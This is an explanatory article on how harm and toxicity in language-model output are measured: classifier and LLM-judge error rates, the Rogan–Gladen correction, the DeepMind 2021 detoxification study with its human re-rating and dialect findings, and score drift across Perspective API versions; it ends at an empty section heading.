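# Do reductions in AI harm hold up when the measure of harm changes?

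## How harm in model output is measured and what a second measure can show

Language models sometimes produce insults, slurs, instructions for crimes and other harmful text, and their developers have spent years trying to reduce it. Detoxification is any method that makes a model write less toxic text or that rewrites toxic text into something acceptable. Developers who report that such a method worked nearly always report a number, such as the share of outputs that count as harmful before and after the change. That number depends on the evaluator that scores the outputs for harm, which may be a word list, a trained classifier, another language model or a group of people. Evaluators disagree about individual texts, so a reduction that looks large under one evaluator may look small or disappear under another.

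### The kinds of evaluator

Word lists are the simplest measure of harm. A program flags any text that contains a listed swear word or slur. The result is easy to check, but this method misses insults made of ordinary words. In red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output, the list often contains refusal phrases instead, and every answer without one counts as harmful.

A harm classifier is a trained model that labels a text as harmful or scores how harmful it is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that scores toxicity. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation, and this became the standard definition in research on model output.

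An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether an output is harmful. It needs no additional training, but different judge models err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about fourteen to one under one prompt, while another judge leaned towards false alarms.

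Human raters are the slowest and most expensive option, and researchers use them least. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used LLM judges, 14 used refusal-phrase lists and 13 used human annotation, often in combination.

Automatic scores still depend on human judgement, because classifiers learn from labels that people assign. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described how they built a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia, in a project from which Perspective API grew. They took about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. They then trained models to predict these judgements from short sequences of characters in the text. The best model learned from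 the share of raters who saw an attack, so seven out of ten became 0.7. This worked better than training on the majority verdict, even for predicting that verdict. The classifier performed as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

A score from such a classifier predicts how one annotator pool, the people who supplied the labels, would judge a text. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's community.

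### From a score to a rate

Most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as harmful. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425. Users of Perspective API usually choose 0.5, but researchers disagree about what that score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, which is unlike any real collection of text. Cutoffs matter for LLM judges as well. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to one set of judgements on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

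The simplest metric is the share of outputs that score above the cutoff. The red-teaming equivalent is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that the evaluator counts as successful. For example, 26 successes in 520 attempts is a rate of 5%.

Research on toxicity mostly uses two other metrics, which Gehman and colleagues introduced. They gave a model the first half of a sentence as a prompt, had it write 25 continuations, and scored each one with Perspective API. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. If the worst continuation scores 0.7 for one prompt and 0.3 for another, expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and probability of toxicity is 50%. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had values of 0.51 and 48% on non-toxic prompts.

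Both metrics describe the worst case and, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, rise with the number of continuations, so figures from 10 continuations are not comparable with figures from 25. The worst-case design also makes it more likely that a harmless prompt result is counted as toxic. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, a prompt with 25 harmless continuations has a 22% chance of counting as toxic (1 − 0.99²⁵). If the evaluator wrongly flags 5%, the chance is 72%.

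### Error rates and agreement

Judging an evaluator requires reference labels, usually from people, that are treated as correct. Two rates describe its errors: the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless texts it flags. The table shows results for one evaluator, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05, on two batches of 1,000 texts.

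| | 100 harmful texts in 1,000 | 20 harmful texts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Measured rate of harm | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |
| Raw agreement with the reference | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. It falls sharply in the second batch, even though the evaluator is as good as before, because harmless texts now outnumber harmful ones by so much that false alarms outnumber correct flags. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives the same calculation for its strongest judge. If 5% of cases contained a fault, 63% of the judge's warnings would be right, but if only 1% did, 25% would be right.

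Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the first batch, the evaluator flags 12.5% of texts and the reference 10%, so random labels with those frequencies would agree on 80% of texts. Actual agreement is 93.5%, which is 13.5 points above chance out of a possible 20, so kappa is 13.5 / 20, or 0.68. In the second batch kappa nearly halves, again with no change in the evaluator. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) advise against choosing evaluators by kappa or precision in *Balanced Accuracy*. A successful safety method makes harm rarer, so both statistics will tend to be lower on the treated model's outputs than on the untreated model's.

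Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even when each rater saw only some of the texts. It compares how often raters disagree about the same text with how often two ratings drawn from the whole pool would disagree. In an example with four texts and three raters per text, all three raters call the first text harmful, two call the second harmful, and none call the other two harmful. Two of the 12 pairs of ratings on the same text disagree, as do 35 of the 66 possible pairs among all 12 ratings, so alpha is 1 − (2/12)/(35/66), or 0.69. Alpha for the Wikipedia raters was 0.45, which Wulczyn and colleagues called in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour.

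### What a claim of reduced harm can assert

"The new model is safer" can mean several things, some of which are more likely than others to fail to hold when the evaluator changes. The weakest claim is that harm fell (direction). Other claims are that one system is the least harmful of several (order), that harm fell by a given amount, in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate (size), and that a given amount of harm remains, such as 2% of outputs being toxic (level). A study can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the level, so asking whether its result "replicated" makes little sense without specifying which claim is meant.

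Some simple algebra shows what to expect. Let p be the true share of harmful outputs. The evaluator flags a fraction TPR of those, and a fraction FPR of the rest, so the measured rate m is

m = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

Collot and colleagues use this equation to compare evaluators. For two systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, and the same error rates on both, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

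m₁ − m₂ = (TPR − FPR)·(p₁ − p₂)

The evaluator shrinks every true difference by multiplying it by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, this factor is positive, so the measure preserves the direction of a change and the order of systems, apart from sampling noise. It generally does not preserve the size of the change or the level of harm.

How much evaluator error distorts the measured size of a reduction depends on how the study expresses that size. Suppose a method cuts the true rate of harmful outputs from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 80%, and three evaluators each have a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8, meaning they correctly flag 80% of harmful outputs.

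| FPR | Measured before | Measured after | Fall in percentage points | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 1.6% | 6.4 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 8.9% | 2.6% | 6.3 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 6.0 | 48% |

The reduction in percentage points is nearly the same under every evaluator, but the percentage reduction drops from 80% to 48%. False alarms set a minimum measured rate, so even a model with no harmful outputs would score 5% under the last evaluator. By contrast, an evaluator that overlooks half of all harm but never raises a false alarm would report half the true rate and still give the correct percentage reduction.

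Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the evaluator with the highest J. In their example, judge A (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.15) beats judge B (TPR 0.57, FPR 0.08). Judge A does preserve more of the gap in percentage points. But for the fall from 10% to 2%, judge A would measure a cut of 23% and judge B a cut of 30%, so the judge with the lower J comes closer to the true 80%. Papers on harm reduction often headline the percentage cut, and for that figure a low FPR matters more than a high J.

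A classifier can report the correct level of harm at one rate of attacks but the wrong level when that rate changes. Wulczyn and colleagues set their cutoff so that misses and false alarms cancelled out. With a true positive rate of 0.63, a false positive rate of 0.0034 and attacks in 0.9% of comments, the classifier reports 0.9%. If attacks then fell by half, it would report 0.62%, a cut of 31% instead of 50%.

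### When the error rates differ between systems

This assumes that the evaluator errs at the same rates on both systems. A safety method can easily break that assumption because it changes how a model writes. Suppose the true rate stays at 10% and the TPR at 0.8, but the treated model avoids swear words and identity terms that used to trigger false alarms, so the FPR falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The measured rate then drops from 12.5% to 8.9%, and a paper could report a 29% reduction in harm even though the true rate did not change.

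A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still report different attack success rates for them when the true rates are the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

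Something close to this happened when Wan and colleagues compared two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One annotator labelled 520 responses from each model by hand, and by those labels the models were about equally vulnerable, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It raised 45 false alarms, 34 of them on Llama-3, so its false positive rate was about 2% for Llama-2 and 7% for Llama-3. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

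Judges often mistake refusals that discuss the danger for harmful responses, and these false alarms can hide a real improvement. For *SARSteer* (2025), a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, annotators checked 500 verdicts of an LLM judge without knowing which model or defence had produced each response. The judge had missed 3 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the risk or suggest an alternative. The paper concludes that its measured improvement is, if anything, too small. That follows provided the false alarms were at least as common on the defended model, which is plausible because a defended model refuses more often. False alarms could even make harm appear to rise when it has fallen. For example, if true harm halves from 10% to 5% while the false-positive rate rises from 0.01 to 0.06,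 the measured rate goes up from 8.9% to 9.7%.

Evaluator error can therefore create apparent effects as well as dilute real ones. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tested this in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, using 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already labelled. Perspective API was 92% accurate on them, but it disproportionately misclassified comments as toxic when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. A standard regression using its labels showed a small negative relationship between the likes a comment received and its toxicity, but no such relationship was detectable with the human labels.

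### Correcting a measured rate

Anyone who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction turns the 12.5% and 6.5% above back into 10% and 2%. It requires a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the evaluator have labelled. The outputs that people call harmful give the TPR, and those they call harmless give the FPR.

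The sample used to check the evaluator has to be large when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues show that uncertainty about the two error rates carries over into the corrected figure, and that it grows when the gap between TPR and FPR is small. By their variance formula, an evaluator with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05, checked against 200 harmless texts, would estimate a true rate of 2% only to within about four percentage points either way. Narrowing that to one point would take about 3,100 harmless texts. Adding harmful texts would hardly help, because when the true rate is this low, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the FPR.

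The correction also requires the TPR to be above the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. It returns a negative rate whenever the measured rate is below the estimated FPR, a limitation that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests. An evaluator with a low TPR misses most cases, so a measured rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, examined an LLM judge that caught about a fifth of the known types of fault in automated transaction agents.

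Using one calibration set for several systems brings back the problem of unequal errors and can make it worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on biology questions, but the same algebra applies to harm. The first model was truly better by 4.8 percentage points. An LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge's J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, so the shared correction divided by a number that was wrong for at least one of them. A different estimator, with separate labels for each model, correctly ranked the first model higher but overstated the gap threefold. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and weakening the claim when the values are low or far apart. For a detoxification study, this means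 labelling outputs from both the original model and the treated one.

### Error or a different definition

So far, "true harm" has meant harm as defined by the reference labels. Two evaluators can also disagree, without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct from its operationalisation. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the procedure used to measure it, such as recording a person's income. The objection that income is a poor measure of status for an artist with a fortune and no salary concerns the operationalisation. Whether inherited wealth should count towards status at all is a dispute about the construct, which better data cannot settle.

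Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the scheme to generative AI, using the example of text that demeans social groups. Researchers must define this broad idea explicitly, for instance by naming the groups and listing linguistic patterns such as likening people to animals, before they choose annotators, write guidelines or train a classifier. A colleague can then object to the definition, for example because it omits slurs, or to the instrument, for example because the annotators missed half of the animal comparisons.

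According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective API requires a comment to be rude or disrespectful and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions to annotators require only one of these conditions. Annotators could therefore label a polite comment toxic because it would drive readers away, even though it doesn't meet the published definition.

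Reading the texts on which evaluators differ can separate classifier errors from differences in how harm is defined. Flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is an error under any sensible definition of harm, but whether a fake product review is harmful depends on the definition. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses in the study by Wan and colleagues were responses to misinformation requests. The correction formula would count those responses as misses and adjust for them, which is right only if the definition of harm includes misinformation.

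Agreement between two evaluators needs the same scrutiny, because they may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach say a measure has convergent validity when it correlates with other measures of the same construct that have already been shown to be valid. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, which counts arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably match those of any other tool built on arrests, and the match would hide the flaw they share. Toxicity research runs a similar risk because, as Hartmann and colleagues observe, the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective API's training data. If a second classifier trained on such labels confirms a reduction that Perspective API found, both may be responding to the same annotators' quirks. Asking a new group of people to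 judge the outputs would be a harder test.

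## Detoxified models re-scored by people: the DeepMind study of 2021

In September 2021, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They detoxified a language model in three ways, scored each version's output automatically with Perspective API, and then had people rate samples of it. The raters also found that toxicity had fallen, roughly in line with the automatic scores. But they disagreed with most of the high scores that remained after strong detoxification. Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text by and about minorities.

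### Three ways to detoxify one model

The model had 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million English web pages. In one intervention, Welbl and colleagues scored the pages with Perspective API, removed every page above a cutoff and trained a new model on the rest. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. These cutoffs are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments, so the filter also removed many pages that the classifier had not clearly identified as toxic.

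Another intervention filtered the model's output. A classifier built on Google's language model BERT scored each continuation for toxicity, and the system accepted the first one that scored below 0.01. If none of four attempts did, it returned the lowest-scoring one.

The remaining intervention was PPLM, a method that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced for steering a model while it writes. A language model keeps a numerical record of the text so far, H, from which it calculates a probability for each possible next word. PPLM adds a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether the text is toxic. Before each word, it calculates g, the direction in which a change to H would most increase the log-probability of the label "toxic", and moves H the opposite way:

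ΔH ← ΔH − α·g / ‖g‖^γ

α sets the size of the step and γ controls how much the length of g matters. After several steps, the model recalculates its word probabilities from H + ΔH and picks the next word. Its parameters never change. On its own, this procedure soon produces unnatural text that only fools the classifier, so PPLM also penalises departures from the original word probabilities and blends the old probabilities with the new. In a test by Dathathri and colleagues, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on text strings optimised to provoke racism. Results on ordinary prompts were uneven, with toxicity falling from 12% to 4% for the prompt "Jews" but rising from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

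Welbl and colleagues used BERT for the output filter so that Perspective API would not both select the outputs and grade them. A classifier that did both would miss the same toxic text both times. The separation was only partial, however. They filtered the training data with Perspective API because it was the closest match to the grader. The BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a set of labelled online comments released by Jigsaw, and the PPLM classifier was trained on another Jigsaw dataset. The three interventions therefore used different classifiers, but these were trained on labels from related sources.

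### The gains on the automatic benchmark

RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark for the automatic test, consists of 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare, Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of Perspective score. About 22,000 of the half-sentence prompts made from them were toxic by Perspective's score and 77,000 were not. The table shows the probability of toxicity separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts.

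| Version | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result (GPT-2 with PPLM) | 49% | 17% |
| DeepMind model, no intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter (0.05) | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The probability of toxicity was 6 times lower than the best earlier result on toxic prompts and 17 times lower on non-toxic ones. The earlier result came from a different model, with only 10 continuations per prompt because PPLM was slow. It would have been higher with 25, so the smaller sample makes the comparison understate the gain. The 17-fold figure also depends on rounding, since a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the reduction between 11-fold and 35-fold. The two filters were enough to produce both reductions,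 reaching 8% and 1% without PPLM.

When the model wrote without a prompt, the combined methods cut the probability of toxicity from 16% to a value that rounds to zero. In DeepMind's summary, Welbl and colleagues suggested that they had "exhausted this metric".

The standard test stops each continuation after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). This can cut a harmless word down to "ass" and cause a false alarm. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and complete sentences, and found the same overall pattern.

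### What the human raters found

For the human study, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations from each of eight versions of the model. At least three people from a pool of 49 contractors rated each one, following instructions adapted from Perspective's. They judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. A rating of "toxic" or "very toxic" counted as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, so the average is the share of ratings in the two toxic categories. The average excludes "not sure" answers, which made up about 1%.

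A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained hardly any high-scoring texts. The researchers therefore took 15% of each sample from texts that scored above 0.75 and another 15% from those between 0.5 and 0.75, then weighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling. For example, if texts above 0.75 made up 15% of the sample but only 1% of real output, each would count one-fifteenth as much as in a plain average.

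Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the original model and 0.48 overall, close to the 0.45 among the Wikipedia raters described earlier. Raters were unsure how to treat sarcasm, neutral reports of violence, quotations of toxic text and slurs that a group has reclaimed.

Average toxicity as rated by people fell as the average Perspective score fell, in a relation that Welbl and colleagues call largely monotonic. The human ratings therefore also showed a reduction, and put the model versions in mostly the same order. Because the raters were new, this was a harder test than a second classifier would have been. But they applied nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's annotators, so their ratings don't show whether that definition is the right one.

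The study was less suited to measuring how much toxicity remained. About 105 of the 300 texts for each version came from the lowest quarter of the score range. If nearly all of a detoxified model's real output falls in that quarter, its weighted average depends almost entirely on those 105 texts. For a true rate of 2%, the estimate would then have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the study could not reliably distinguish a model with 1% toxic output from one with 3%.

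### High scores that people rejected

As detoxification got stronger, Perspective's average score for continuations it rated above 0.75 stayed at about 0.85, while the average human score for these texts dropped to near zero. Welbl and colleagues conclude that most of the texts still predicted to be toxic were false positives. The evidence is weakest for the most heavily treated version, which combined all three methods and had only three texts in this range.

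Precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer, so the error formula predicts this pattern even if the classifier is as good as before. The false positives are therefore partly a sign that detoxification worked. But they also make any further fall in the score weaker evidence of lower toxicity, because a developer could achieve it by removing harmless text that the classifier mislabels as toxic.

Perspective API was also being used on model outputs, although it is intended for scoring human comments. Gehman and colleagues had already found some sign that it is less accurate on model outputs. They labelled 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and their labels agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs. In the DeepMind study, the BERT classifier's scores correlated better with the human ratings than those of Perspective, the usual grader, for seven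 of the eight versions.

Some of the false positives are absurd. Welbl and colleagues print seven texts with high toxicity scores from a model with filtered training data and filtered output, including a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for lessons in double bass and bassoon (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. Welbl and colleagues do not name a cause, but those letters may have led the classifier to score the texts as toxic.

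Other false positives involve words for social groups. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts that mentioned "gay" and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This quick check by a single reader supports the view that identity terms cause many false positives, but does not show that they cause most of them.

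Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems in other systems. For *Lost in Moderation*, they sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API, and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Perspective's false-positive rate was 3% on Civil Comments but 42% on HateXplain, a set of short posts with explicit language. It also missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a largely synthetic dataset of hate speech that avoids slurs. Perspective could therefore rate a model as much less toxic than human readers would if the model had learned to replace open insults with implied prejudice.

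Newer safety classifiers also flag mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three of them on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. All three flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. This alone does not prove bias, since the sentences may have differed in other ways. Two annotators also read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the classifiers flagged. That figure does not estimate how often the classifiers are wrong in normal use, because the sample deliberately overrepresented sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators judged whether to remove a text rather than whether it was toxic.

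Perspective API was still the tool usually used to score toxicity. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a larger Google language model, adapted the DeepMind study's method three months later and again scored the outputs with Perspective.

### Prompts in two dialects

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether detoxification worked equally well across dialects. They used tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English, the paper's term for the variety associated with white Americans, to prompt the original model and the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

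| | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of toxicity (Perspective), original | 72% | 59% |
| Probability of toxicity (Perspective), filtered | 22% | 14% |
| Average human toxicity, original | 0.11 (standard error 0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Average human toxicity, filtered | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective still rated the filtered model as more toxic after African-American English prompts than after others. Average human ratings show no such gap, and Welbl and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on automatic evaluation alone. Two other findings also give reason to distrust the gap in Perspective's scores. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets themselves above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the other tweets, and earlier research had found that such classifiers overrate toxicity in this dialect.

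However, the human ratings are too imprecise to settle the matter. After filtering, the difference between the dialects is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, which is consistent with a sizeable gap in either direction. The two rows of results also measure different things. Perspective's figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations crosses a cutoff, while the human figure is an average for single continuations. If every prompt in a dialect carried the same risk, probabilities of 22% and 14% would mean that about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations cross the cutoff. Detecting a gap that small would take thousands of rated texts per dialect. The gap per continuation would be larger if a few prompts caused most of the toxicity, but the published figures do not show whether they did.

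The ratings better support the claim that toxicity fell for both dialects. Each fall is smaller than two standard errors, but both are in the same direction as the changes in Perspective's scores and the larger human study. It remains unclear whether the filtered model is equally toxic in response to both dialects.

### The cost in coverage

Detoxification also affected what the models could write about, which toxicity scores don't measure. The usual test is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. The model with the strictest training filter had about the same loss on general web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Human raters, however, judged all versions about equally grammatical and comprehensible.

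The increase in loss was uneven. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most. Tweets in African-American English had a higher loss from the start (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. C4 contained little of this dialect even before the filtering. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the word list used to clean C4 is known to remove the dialect disproportionately.

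Xu, Pathak and colleagues reported a similar finding in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), five months before the DeepMind study. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which, like loss, is higher when a model predicts a text badly. One method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities. They also varied the strength of another method, GeDi. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 at GeDi's strongest setting.

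Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2. They rated the continuations from all four methods as less toxic, so toxicity fell by this measure too, but quality dropped more when the prompt was in African-American English. Continuations often changed the subject or made no sense.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels used to train the classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups are unusually common in texts labelled toxic. A method that avoids whatever a classifier associates with toxicity will therefore also avoid the dialect and mentions of the groups. The lost coverage and the false positives would then both result from the same classifier errors, and a falling score can partly reflect the loss of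 harmless text about minorities.

A filter can have such effects while barely raising the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter which accepts any given text with probability at least ε raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter accepted each text about female actors with a probability of only one in a hundred million. The loss per token on a 500-token text would rise by less than 0.04, although the system would almost never produce such a text. So while a large increase in loss for one group is evidence of bias, a small increase does not rule it out.

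Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond the methods of 2021. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared filters for training data and found that they reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups even less represented. Developers now also train models with reward models, which score answers by predicting human preferences. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting these preferences for African-American English, and often scored it below mainstream English. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), by contrast, every reward model tested favoured one dialect on some tasks and the other dialect on different tasks. Adding a fixed bonus for one dialect would not remove such a bias.

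## The same texts scored by a later version of Perspective API

A toxicity score can change even when the text and the name of the evaluator stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API repeatedly without giving users a version number, so scores from 2020 and 2023 may come from different classifiers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with the API to test how much this matters. Measured toxicity dropped sharply. In a well-known ranking of language models, models with similar scores changed places, but the group with the lowest scores still ranked ahead of the rest.

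### How Perspective API became the standard

Jigsaw built Perspective to help websites moderate their comment sections. Besides toxicity, it scores related attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media.

Researchers adopted Perspective partly because it was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. In their 2026 review of its use, Hartmann and colleagues also point to Google's reputation and a network effect. Once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective, later studies had to use it too to get comparable results. The review found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training data, 50 used it to study online discussion,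 83 tested it as a classifier and 18 critiqued it.

Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data.

Comparing results across years requires a stable scale, which Perspective did not have. Jigsaw retrained the classifier to correct errors and keep up with changes in language, but users could not choose an older version or look up what had changed. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned there that scores might also change without notice. A reader who sees "scored with Perspective API" in a paper therefore cannot tell which version of the classifier produced the scores.

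### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

Gehman and colleagues scored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023. The number of prompts above the usual toxicity cutoff of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts in the Pozzobon paper's table give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

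The full sentences, which Gehman and colleagues had spread evenly over the score range, show how far the scale had moved.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Half of the sentences counted as toxic in 2020, but only a quarter did in 2023. A model that wrote these sentences in both years would appear to have halved its toxicity.

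Some of the largest changes were clear corrections. In 2020, Perspective scored the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87 and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" at 0.84. In 2023, it scored them at 0.01 and 0.11. Prompts containing Indian names or technical terms such as "IoT" also dropped from high scores to nearly zero. The later version was also better at recognising swear words inside longer words, and a prompt with the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78.

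These examples come from the ten most extreme changes in each direction, so they do not show how many of the 10,000 relabelled prompts were corrections. Pozzobon and colleagues did not ask people to rate the prompts. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common among prompts that went from toxic to non-toxic. The later version may have learned to raise fewer false alarms over such words, but it may also have missed real insults in some of these prompts.

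Part of the drop may reflect a change of scale. If the later version gave every text a score 0.1 lower than before, thousands of texts would fall below 0.5 even though their order stayed the same. Keeping the cutoff at 0.5 would then have the same effect as raising it to 0.6 under the old version. A uniform shift cannot be the whole explanation, because the football club's score fell from 0.87 to 0.01 and scores for different attributes moved by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured these changes with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. It was 0.19 for threats, 0.10 for toxicity and 0.05 for flirtation.

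### How small changes reorder a ranking

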